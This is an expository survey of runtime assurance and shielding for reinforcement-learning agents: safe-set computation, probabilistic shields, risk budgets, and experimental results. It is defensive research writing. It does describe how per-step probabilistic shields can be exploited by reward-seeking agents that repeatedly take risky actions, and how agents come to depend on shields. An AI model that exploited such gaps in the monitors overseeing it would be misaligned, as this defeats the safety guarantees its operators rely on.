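# Shields, Simplex and runtime assurance around unrestricted optimizers

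## What a runtime safety layer does and how its safe set is found

Runtime assurance is the engineering practice of keeping a system safe while it operates, without first proving that its main controller is safe. Engineers let a powerful but unproven controller run the machine, while a small, verified component checks each action the controller proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists road vehicles, walking robots, manipulator arms, and collision avoidance for aircraft and spacecraft among its uses. The practice also appeals to people who work on machine learning, because neural networks are often too complex for rigorous proofs about their behaviour. How far it could help with general-purpose AI depends on what such a safety layer guarantees and what that guarantee assumes.

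### The optimizer and the layer around it

The unproven controller is the optimizer, the component responsible for performance. Engineers also call it the primary, advanced or high-performance controller. It may be a neural network, a planning program or a human pilot.

Much of the theory assumes that the optimizer uses reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error. At each time step the learner (the "agent") observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the step went. For a delivery drone, the state might include its position and speed, and the reward might be large on delivery and slightly negative for every second in the air. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

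The standard model of this setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) writes the return as R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

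That formula does not rule out a disaster. A designer can attach a penalty to crashes, but the agent weighs that penalty against other quantities, and an agent that learns by trial and error may have to crash to learn that crashing is bad. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a trained agent that always takes the action it rates best is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

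Formal verification can guarantee that a system meets a written specification by proving it for every possible behaviour, whereas testing samples only some behaviours. The strictest proofs are detailed enough for a computer to check. But formal verification struggles with large systems, and learning systems are harder still to verify. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody knows a learning system's behaviour in advance, so there is nothing definite to verify.

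Runtime assurance avoids this problem by verifying something smaller. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer et al., 2015) gives the example of a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The full controller may use car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, and may coordinate with other lights, so it could be infeasible to prove correct. But only a few rules are needed to prevent deaths: the two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. A small circuit can enforce these rules on any controller, however complicated.

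With such a layer in place, the system runs in a loop:

1. Sensors report the current state.
2. The optimizer proposes an action.
3. The monitor, a verified component, checks whether the action is safe in that state.
4. If it is, the action goes through unchanged. If not, the fallback, a simpler and trusted controller or a fixed safe action, takes its place.
5. The environment responds, partly to the action and partly for reasons of its own, and the loop starts again.

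The monitor and fallback together form the safety layer, a function that takes the state x and the desired input u_des and returns the actual input u_act. According to Hobbs and colleagues, u_act must keep the system safe and, subject to that, should stay as close as possible to u_des. Because the function doesn't depend on how the optimizer works, engineers can replace or retrain the optimizer without verifying the safety layer again.

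A runtime safety layer restricts which actions an optimizer may take, but lets it choose the best allowed action it can find. Soft optimization instead limits how hard the system searches for the best action. For example, a quantilizer samples at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions.

### Safety and liveness

The monitor needs a rule to check against, and only some kinds of rule are suitable. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one must prove about a program into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as "the drone never hits a building." A liveness property states that something must happen, such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination."

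The technical meaning of "safety" differs slightly from the everyday one. A rule that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds after opening is a safety property, even if its only purpose is to reduce wear on the valve. A requirement that an ambulance eventually arrive is a liveness property, not a safety property, even if someone's life depends on it.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. Let a run be an infinite sequence of states, and let a property P be the set of runs that satisfy it. Then:

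- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning such that no continuation of that beginning lies in P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in P.

A violation of a safety property therefore happens at an identifiable moment and can't be repaired afterward. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of behaviour. For example, a drone that has circled for ten hours may still deliver its package. Adding a deadline makes this a safety property. If the drone must arrive within 30 minutes and hasn't arrived by minute 31, it has violated the property, even if it arrives later.

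Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, if a drone must deliver its package without ever hitting a building, never hitting a building is the safety property and eventually delivering the package is the liveness property. A monitor that can enforce only safety properties therefore covers a well-defined part of what a designer wants, and the optimizer has to achieve the rest.

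### What a monitor can enforce

In a classic result from computer security, *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that monitors can enforce only safety properties if they work by watching a running program's steps and terminating it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and operating system access controls are monitors of this kind.

A monitor observes only one run, so whether a run satisfies the rule must depend on that run alone. This excludes some familiar policies, such as a ban on leaking a secret, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would do in other runs where the secret is different. The monitor also has no information about future steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow a beginning that breaks the rule on the chance that later steps will correct it. Finally, if the monitor rejects a run, it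 must do so after finitely many steps. A rule that meets all these conditions is by definition a safety property.

Schneider's examples show what a monitor can and cannot enforce. A monitor with two internal states can enforce the rule "send no message after reading a file". It moves from the first state to the second when the program reads a file, and in the second state it stops the program at any attempt to send. For an online shop, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything other than deliver once a customer has paid. It cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing and, however long that lasts, could still deliver later.

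The converse of Schneider's result does not hold, so monitors of this kind cannot enforce some safety properties. One example is a rule that no user may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property because a breach happens at a definite moment, but halting the program cannot prevent the breach because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, a halting monitor can enforce it. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined Schneider's setting by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Schneider's result also requires that the monitor see every relevant step, which security engineers call complete mediation, and that the program be unable to tamper with the monitor.

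Monitors that can do more than halt a program can enforce more policies. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied editing monitors, which can suppress a program's actions or insert their own. An editing monitor can hold back a series of actions while behaving towards the program as if they had gone through, then release them once the series becomes acceptable. For example, a rule might require any program that does anything at all to eventually perform an audit. A halting monitor can't enforce this rule because it is a liveness property. An editing monitor can enforce it by withholding every action until the program performs the audit, then releasing them all at once. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect, so the rule is still satisfied. Ligatti and colleagues proved that editing monitors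 can enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can, along with some liveness properties and some rules that are neither.

The trick works only when the monitor can wait, so it suits database transactions well. It fails for actions whose effects lie outside the monitor's control. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. A monitor cannot pretend to send it, wait for the reply, see what the program does with the reply, and then decide not to send the email.

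Controllers of physical machines nearly always have to act immediately. A drone in a gust, for example, needs a command now. The shields described by Bloem and colleagues must therefore correct a wrong output at once, without knowing what inputs will follow, and they cannot halt the system or add or remove time steps. They can only replace one action with another at the same time step. In Schneider's analysis, replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one does not differ materially from halting, so the enforceable rules are still safety properties. The two differ in practice, however, because a halted program stays harmless, while a car whose control software has stopped is still moving. A monitor that replaces actions has to ensure that an acceptable substitute always exists, which requires looking ahead.

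### Why one step ahead is not enough

A runtime monitor has to intervene while an accident can still be avoided, so blocking only the actions that lead directly to one is not enough. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a car heading for a cliff. Just before the fall, every available action leads over the edge, so a monitor that blocks one of them has no safe alternative. The car has to slow down long before anything abnormal is visible.

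For this reason engineers distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains the states in which nothing bad is happening now. The safe set contains the states from which some choice of actions can avoid harm forever, whatever the modelled environment does. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so it is in the constraint set, but it is not in the safe set. For a car at distance d from the wall with speed v and a constant braking rate b, the constraint set is d > 0 and the safe set is roughly d > v²/(2b). With strong brakes (b = 8 metres per second squared), a car at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop.

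According to Könighofer and colleagues, older work on runtime enforcement mostly looked at the sequence of events so far and intervened when that sequence was about to break a rule. This can be too late for a learning system that acts on the physical world, so the monitor needs a model of what the environment may do next.

### Computing the safe set

The usual way to build in that foresight is to treat control as a game between the agent and its environment. Designers start from the Markov decision process and drop the probabilities, keeping only the list of outcomes that each action might have. In each round the agent chooses an action, the environment chooses one of the possible outcomes, and the agent loses if the system ever enters an unsafe state. A strategy that keeps the system safe whatever the environment chooses also keeps it safe when the outcomes depend on something undirected,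 such as wind. Designers can use this worst-case view when they lack the data to estimate probabilities.

Game theorists call the set of states from which the agent can always avoid losing the winning region; control theorists speak of the viability kernel. It is the safe set under other names. The method for finding it, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sets it out, works backwards from the accidents:

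1. Begin with a set D that contains exactly the unsafe states.
2. Add to D every state in which, for each action of the agent, the environment has some reply that leads into D.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

The states outside D at the end form the safe set. A state is added to D only if, for each action the agent could take, some reply leads into D. One bad action is not enough, since the agent can avoid it.

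In a safe state, the monitor allows an action if every possible response from the environment leads to a safe state, and blocks it otherwise. At least one action is always allowed, because the second step would have added the state to D if there were none.

If there are finitely many states, the procedure always stops, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the game graph, which is the number of states plus the number of moves between them. The graph may be enormous, but designers can shrink it by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety. For example, a model for keeping a drone from hitting buildings must include positions and wind, but not the delivery address.

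### A robot beside a drop

A small example shows the whole calculation. A robot stands on a track of cells numbered 0 to 5. Cell 5 is a drop, and the robot falls if it reaches or passes that cell. On each turn the robot moves by −1, 0 or +1. The wind then pushes it 0 or 1 cells towards the drop, or 0 or 2 cells if the turn began in cell 4, where the gusts are stronger. If the robot tries to move left from cell 0, a wall keeps it there, and then the wind acts.

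The unsafe set is cell 5, so D starts as {5}. The first pass adds cell 4, because every action there can end in cell 5. If the robot moves left, it reaches cell 3, and a gust of 2 can carry it to cell 5. If it stays or moves right, it can also end up in cell 5. Cell 3 stays out of D because, although moving right could end in cell 5, moving left leads only to cell 2 or 3. Cells 0 to 2 also stay out, because the robot cannot reach cell 5 from them in one turn.

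In the second pass, D is {4, 5}. Cell 3 still has a good action, since moving left ends in cell 2 or 3 and neither is in D. Cells 0, 1 and 2 have good actions too. The pass adds no cells to D, so the procedure stops, and the safe set is cells 0 to 3.

| Cell at start of turn | Move left leads to | Stay leads to | Move right leads to | Monitor allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | all three |
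| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | all three |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | left, stay |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 or the drop | left |
| 4 | 3 or the drop | 4 or the drop | the drop | (lost) |

In cell 2, moving right cannot cause a fall on that turn, so a monitor that checked only one step ahead would allow it. But the move can put the robot in cell 4, where the wind can make it fall whatever the robot does. The correct monitor therefore blocks the move, two turns before the possible accident. In cell 3 the monitor allows only a move to the left, so the safety layer in effect controls the robot there.

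"Move left" also works as a fallback, because it keeps the robot safe when it starts from any cell in the safe set. Standing still would not work from any of those cells, because the wind could push the robot along one cell at a time. The recoverable set of a particular fallback can therefore be much smaller than the safe set.

The same procedure handles rules that involve time, as long as the state includes the history they depend on. If a rule forbids the robot from ending two turns in a row in cell 3, the designer splits cell 3 into two states, "just arrived" and "still here", and marks the second as unsafe. A robot that has just arrived in cell 3 then can't be guaranteed to stay safe, because a gust of 1 would cancel its move to the left. The safe set shrinks to cells 0 to 2, so the monitor blocks a move to the right as early as cell 1. This restriction follows from the calculation, so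 the designer doesn't have to write it.

The computation can also show that there is no safe set. If the wind pushed by 0 or 2 in every cell, the first pass would remove cell 4, the second cell 3, the third cell 2 and the fourth everything that remained. If the wind then always pushed by 2, the robot could not stay safe, whichever cell it started in. No monitor can absolutely guarantee safety in such a case, even if pushes of 2 are so rare that a real robot might last for years. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests lowering the requirement where possible, for example by accepting a small probability of harm over a limited time.

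### The guarantee

The absolute kind of safety layer guarantees that the system never enters an unsafe state, whatever actions any optimizer proposes, if two conditions hold. The system must start in the safe set, and the model must list, for each state and action, every outcome the real environment can produce.

The proof is by induction. The system starts in the safe set. In any state in that set, at least one action passes the monitor's test, and the safety layer executes only actions that pass. Each of those actions keeps the system in the set under every outcome on the list, and the real outcome is on the list, so the next state is also in the set. The system therefore never leaves the safe set, and since that set contains no unsafe states, the system never reaches one.

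This argument doesn't depend on the optimizer, which may be well trained, untrained, choosing at random or trying to crash. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this requirement, called "strong safety", under which the shield must make every policy safe, including policies that use chance and policies that depend on the entire history of the run. The monitor described here also blocks no action that it could safely allow, a property called maximal permissiveness in supervisory control theory. If the robot earns a reward for every turn that ends in cell 3, a good optimizer will learn to wait in cell 2 for a gust, step back and wait again. This keeps the robot at the edge of the safe set, where the guarantee holds just as it does in cell 0.

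What the guarantee leaves out is success. A robot that sits by the wall for ever satisfies it perfectly.

The safety guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. In the proof that Alshiekh and colleagues give for their shields, the system can break its specification only after the environment has done something that the model excludes. After a failure, the designer therefore knows to check the model. Suppose that strong gusts also reach cell 3, but the designer did not know this. The robot is in cell 3, the monitor permits only a move to the left, the robot makes that move, and a gust of 2 pushes it to cell 4. It is now outside the safe set, and the theorem does not cover what happens next. The safety layer can only apply a fallback rule prepared in advance, such as taking the least dangerous action available. Here that is another move to the left, which saves the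 robot if the wind is calm.

A designer who suspects such gusts can add them to the list. Hobbs and colleagues recommend models of this kind, which explicitly allow for differences between the real system and its idealized equations. However, the robot then has less room to move. If a gust of 2 is possible in cell 3, the safe set shrinks to cells 0 to 2, and the monitor allows the robot only to move left in cell 2, even when the air is still.

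## Shields in reinforcement learning

The monitor on the robot's track is an example of a shield, a safety layer that a program computes from a formal model and a safety property. Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that run indefinitely and respond to inputs, such as their traffic-light controller. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning in a paper released in 2017 and presented at a conference in 2018. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method that checks actions with a theorem prover.

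Shielding is harder when the controller is still learning. A traffic-light controller is finished when it goes into service, but a learning agent starts by trying actions more or less at random, so the shield has to work from the first step of training. The agent also learns from the consequences of its actions, so a shield that changes those actions affects what the agent learns.

### Before or after the agent's choice

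Engineers can place a shield before or after the agent's choice. A pre-shield acts first:

1. The shield reads the current state and looks up which actions are safe there.
2. It passes the list of safe actions to the agent.
3. The agent picks one of them, usually the one it rates highest.
4. The environment responds, and the agent learns from the reward.

A post-shield acts after the agent, like the monitor in the basic runtime assurance loop. The agent picks from all its actions, and the shield replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe.

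A pre-shield leaves the final decision with the agent, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several popular algorithms have "masked" versions that do, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), which most of the experiments described below use. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but the designer has to choose what action it substitutes for an unsafe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) suggests a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. The last option disturbs the agent's learned behaviour least.

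A post-shield also makes it unclear which action earned the reward. Suppose a car's agent proposes to accelerate towards a cliff and the shield brakes instead. If the learning algorithm credits the reward for braking to "accelerate", the agent learns that accelerating near a cliff brings the car to a gentle stop. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends crediting the action that the shield chose. The designer can also reduce the reward for risky proposals, so that the agent learns to stop making them.

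Some learning algorithms have a proof that, given enough experience, they converge on the best policy in a Markov decision process. The proof still applies with a shield if the shield's rule stays fixed, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. With a pre-shield, some states of this new process offer fewer actions. With a post-shield, a blocked action a has the effects of its substitute f(s, a), so the new transition probabilities are P′(s, a, s′) = P(s, f(s, a), s′). The agent converges on the best policy for the new process. If the designer alters the shield during training, the effects of an action in a given state can change over time. The definition of a Markov decision process excludes such changes, so the proof no longer applies.

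### Shields that accept some risk

Sometimes no shield can guarantee safety. A drone's shield can't rule out a collision if other aircraft fly erratically enough, and sensors occasionally fail. Assuming that sensors never fail is too optimistic, but if the model lets them fail at every step, there may be no safe action left. Probabilistic shields use a model that includes the probabilities of such events, and they allow a small chance of harm.

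Given unlimited time, an event with even a tiny fixed chance at each step will almost certainly happen. Designers therefore often limit the risk over a horizon of h steps, such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery. The shield then needs to know the smallest probability of harm that any policy could achieve over those steps. Call this number v_h(s) for a state s. A short recursion computes it:

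- If s is unsafe, v_h(s) = 1 for every h.
- If s is not unsafe, v₀(s) = 0, because no steps remain in which harm could happen.
- For other cases, the risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to: risk_h(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · v_{h−1}(s′), summed over all next states s′. Then v_h(s) is the smallest of these risks over all actions a.

The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

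The windy version of the robot's track, which had no safe set at all, shows how this works. The wind there pushes the robot by 0 or 2 cells, whichever cell it is in. Suppose that pushes of 2 happen 10% of the time, and that the designer accepts a 5% chance of a fall within three turns. With one turn left, only cell 4 carries any unavoidable risk: the robot's best move is to the left, and a gust still carries it over the edge 10% of the time. With two turns left, cell 3 carries a risk of 1%, because a robot that moves left from there has a 10% chance of ending in cell 4, where it faces a further 10%. One more round gives the three-turn risks:

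| Cell | Move left | Stay | Move right | Shield allows at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | all three |
| 1 | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | all three |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 10.9% | left, stay |
| 3 | 1% | 10.9% | 19% | left |
| 4 | 10.9% | 19% | 100% | none |

In cell 4, every action exceeds the threshold, so Pranger and Könighofer's software permits only the least risky one, a move to the left.

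### How small risks add up

This kind of shield has a serious flaw, because it checks each step without counting the risk from earlier steps. Suppose an agent can choose between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which causes a disaster 8% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The designer wants the risk of disaster over four steps to stay below 10%. At the first step, the shield calculates the risk of taking B once and then A for the rest of the run. This is 8%, so it allows B. If nothing goes wrong, the shield gets the same result at the second step and allows B again. But an agent that takes B twice has a risk of 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, and one that takes it all four times has a risk of 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%.

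The shield checks whether the agent could still be safe from now on, and in this example it always could be. A cautious agent would stop after using B once, but an agent that gets more reward from B has an incentive to use it every time. The flaw therefore affects the reward-seeking optimizers that shields are supposed to contain.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses a similar example and still argues for this test. A shield that allowed B only once would be harder to compute, and would restrict the agent because of past risks that caused no harm. Banning B works in this example, but in other cases the same principle can block every action even when safe policies exist. This defence makes sense if the designer only wants the achievable future risk to be low at every moment. However, the test does not limit the risk over the whole run to 10%, which is how most people would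 read the specification.

A horizon that is too short can cause a similar failure. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but may lead the agent into an unsafe state. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the higher-reward road and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe, and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

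### A budget for risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, repair the flaw by giving the agent a risk budget. The budget is a number q between 0 and 1 that becomes part of the state, and it starts at the limit p for the whole run. Whenever the agent acts, it must also state a budget α(s′) for each state s′ that could come next. The shield accepts the choice if two conditions hold:

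- The new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, average no more than the current one: Σ P(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ q.
- No new budget is lower than the least risk achievable from that state. For an unsafe state this minimum is 1.

The first condition means the budget cannot rise on average, so its expected value never exceeds p. An unsafe state always requires a budget of 1, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected budget. The risk over the whole run is therefore at most p, and no horizon is needed.

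In the example with actions A and B, the agent starts with a budget of 10%. If it takes B, the disaster branch needs a budget of 1, which uses 8 of the 10 percentage points. The other branch's budget α must satisfy 0.08 + 0.92α ≤ 0.10, so α is at most about 2.2%. A second use of B would need 8%, so the shield rejects it. The agent may still randomize and take B with probability of about 27%, which uses exactly the remaining budget and brings the total risk to 10%.

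Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if the shield uses the exact minimum risks, the best policy it allows is as good as the best policy that respects the limit. But the agent has more to learn, because both its states and its actions now include budgets. The designer must also know the transition probabilities that matter for safety.

The experiments used small simulated tasks with safety limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest task was a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 states. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training. They learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO in most tasks, and much more slowly in two tasks where the shortest way to the goal passed close to lava. They earned more reward than agents trained with two standard methods that build the safety limit into the learning process instead of blocking actions.

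### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The budget method needs the agent's cooperation because the agent has to state its budgets. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that only watches what an agent does cannot match this method. For any limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there are environments where no such shield can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with some acceptable agent.

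To prove this, suppose a fair coin sends the agent into one of two rooms, each offering a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the limit on the total risk of disaster is 50%. An agent that would choose disaster in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 50%, which is acceptable. An agent that would choose it in both has a risk of 100%. A shield that allows the disastrous action in both rooms lets the second agent exceed the limit, while a shield that blocks it in either room interferes with an acceptable agent. When an agent proposes the disastrous action in the first room, the right decision depends on what it would have done in the other room, which the shield never observes.

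Schneider's monitors had the same limitation. They could not stop a program from leaking secrets, because whether one run leaks depends on other runs. The budget method avoids the problem by making the agent choose a risk budget for each outcome before the coin lands. The agent may assign 100% to the first room and 0% to the second, or the reverse, but the average cannot exceed 50%. With a limit of zero the conflict disappears, so an absolute shield can be permissive without requiring the agent to set budgets.

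Heck and colleagues offer several compromises for agents that state no budgets. An "optimistic" shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken and allows only the safest actions once the total would pass the limit. It never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it can't guarantee that the limit will hold, because it assumes the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on every path not taken. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about those paths. It guarantees that the limit will hold, but in the tests it allowed no more than an absolute shield would.

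A more useful compromise is to build the shield from a log of situations and the actions the agent tries to take in them. The designer starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through the log one choice at a time. The designer permits each choice if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow stays within the risk limit. The shield can also grow this way while the agent is operating, but only between episodes. An update in the middle of an episode would bring back the problem in the coin example, since the shield could add the permission for whichever room the agent happened to be in.

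Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four small simulated tasks. In one, an agent manages power and tries to serve as many incoming requests as possible before a battery runs out. In another, it flies a delivery drone. The table gives results for an agent that pursues reward and ignores safety. The step-by-step shield in the table blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest action by more than a set margin.

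| Shield | Power management, limit 1%: risk | Actions allowed | Drone, limit 20%: risk | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | all | 24.0% | all |
| Absolute | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Step-by-step | 47.9% | all | 24.0% | all |
| Built from a log | 1.0% | 79.2% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built during operation | 1.0% | 79.0% | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The step-by-step shield did nothing in either case. The shields built from records stayed within the limits, and in the drone task they allowed the agent far more than the absolute shield did. But they needed more resources. On the drone task, the shield built during operation used about 430 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 2 for the absolute shield, and answered about 700 queries per second, compared with 2,700. In most tasks, a shield built from a log needed about 40,000 steps of data before its permissions levelled off. The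 result also depends on the order of the records, because permitting a useless action early can use up allowed risk that a more useful action would need later.

### Training with and without a shield

Shielded agents are safer and often learn faster, because they spend less time on failures. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2025, demonstrates this with a simulated delivery drone on a grid. In the first demonstration, the drone must avoid buildings and a second drone. In the shield's model, the second drone actively tries to cause a collision, and a pre-shield with an absolute guarantee blocks any move that could let it succeed. The agent earns a reward for reaching its target and loses some for a collision and a little for every step. Over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about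 as much reward as the shielded agent, which never collided and reached that level in a fraction of the time.

The second demonstration replaces the hostile drone with wind, which has a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each move. The pre-shields are probabilistic, with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions. But the agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0. The unshielded agent learned to fly the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. The shields with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 still allowed the drone to pass between the buildings, slightly farther from them. The shield with a threshold of 0 forced it to fly all the way around, which reduced its reward.

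Pranger and Könighofer ran similar experiments in 2026 on an extended version of MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds for reinforcement learning. In one task the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of sliding in the direction the tile slopes. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling in. With pre-shields at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the other task an adversary patrols the grid, and the shield had a threshold of zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to evade the adversary and its reward stayed low. Each result is an average of five runs.

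These experiments show what shields can do in favourable conditions. The MiniGrid software generates the shield's model from the environment's definition, so the model is correct by construction. The worlds are also small, and Pranger and Könighofer name as a limitation that their software has to list every state. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, other shielding methods have handled models with billions of states, but real applications may require models with far more. Researchers have only recently begun to try shields in robotics and autonomous driving.

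Shields can also slow learning down. An agent sometimes needs experience of dangerous states to understand its task, and a strict shield may keep it from finding the best policy. Brorholt and colleagues saw this in experiments where the agent explored by taking a random action on 5% of its steps. In their standard set-up, these could include actions the shield forbids. When they confined exploration to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route, and so missed better routes in two of the five tasks. Letting the agent explore outside the shield solved this problem but exposed it to real danger during training.

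### Whether agents come to depend on the shield

An agent can train safely behind a shield without learning to act safely. With a pre-shield, the agent never tries the blocked actions, so it never experiences their consequences. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* counts this as a benefit, because the shield enforces the rule and the designer can use a simpler reward. But if someone later removes the shield, the agent's training gives it no reason to avoid those actions.

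In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Hamilton, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) compared agents trained with and without a safety layer and found that agents sometimes come to depend on it.

In experiments by Brorholt and colleagues, the shield changed during training. After the first change, the agents' rewards dropped in three of the five tasks, then recovered as the agents adapted. This offers some indirect evidence that the agents had fitted their behaviour to one particular shield. That is harmless if the shield stays unchanged, but engineers who plan to replace or relax it should expect to retrain the agent, and should not treat its good record with the shield as evidence of how it would behave without one.

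### When the probabilities are unknown

The guarantees so far assume that the designer knows how likely each outcome is, but usually the designer has only data. The simplest approach is to estimate each probability from how often the outcome was observed and treat the estimate as exact. A few lucky observations can then make a dangerous action look safe.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an interval that very probably contains the true value. It then treats safety as a game against an adversary that may pick any probabilities within the intervals. The shield keeps a risk budget, as in the 2025 method, but calculates it for the adversary's worst choice. If every true probability lies inside its interval, every policy the shield allows respects the limit. The designer chooses the confidence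 level for this condition, which was 95% in the experiments.

For this guarantee, the designer needs samples of every action in every state that matters for safety. In the experiments, these came from a simulator. The designer must also know which outcomes are possible, or know a minimum probability that applies to every possible outcome, because data alone cannot show that something never happens. If a strong gust has not appeared in 1,000 trials, a 95% interval of the kind used here still includes probabilities of up to 0.37% for it.

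The experiments used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, with up to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Shields built from simple estimates often broke the safety limit with small or moderate numbers of samples. The robust shields stayed within it, earning less reward at first, then more as data accumulated and the intervals narrowed. In one Pacman variant, the intervals were initially so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The safety figures come from only 15 test episodes per configuration, averaged over three runs, which is too few to confirm a small risk, so the evidence for the method is mostly its proof.

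Brorholt and colleagues study a harder case, in which the agent has no simulator that can start from any chosen state and must gather its data while learning. Their adaptive shield starts with a list of possible outcomes but no probabilities. The system counts outcomes as the agent acts, and every 1,000 episodes it recalculates the probability intervals and the shield. The designer can choose a robust or an optimistic interpretation of these intervals. If an action's risk is estimated at between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

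The robust reading is safer for any given action, but it can keep the agent on a familiar route when an unfamiliar one is safer, because the familiar route has narrower intervals. In a simulated aircraft task, the final policy with the standard robust shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the shield's 5% threshold. For most of that task no action met the threshold, so the shield could only allow those closest to the safest. In another task, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, 99.2% of episodes were unsafe without a shield and about 4% were unsafe with the adaptive shield. That was similar to the 4.5% with a shield that knew the true probabilities, but the adaptive shield's agent earned less than half as much reward.

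Adaptive shielding gives up most of the formal guarantee. The standard version uses intervals with no statistical guarantee. The shield also ignores past risk, so it has the same flaw as step-by-step checking, and the agent's random exploration bypasses the shield.

Other researchers have tried to do without a complete list of states. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) covers systems whose states vary continuously, such as position and speed. It uses data to estimate a set of states in which the system can remain for N steps with high probability. The proof assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights, and it covers only a set fixed in advance. If engineers reuse the same data to search for the set and keep updating it while the agent learns, they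 can still use the method, but the proof no longer applies.

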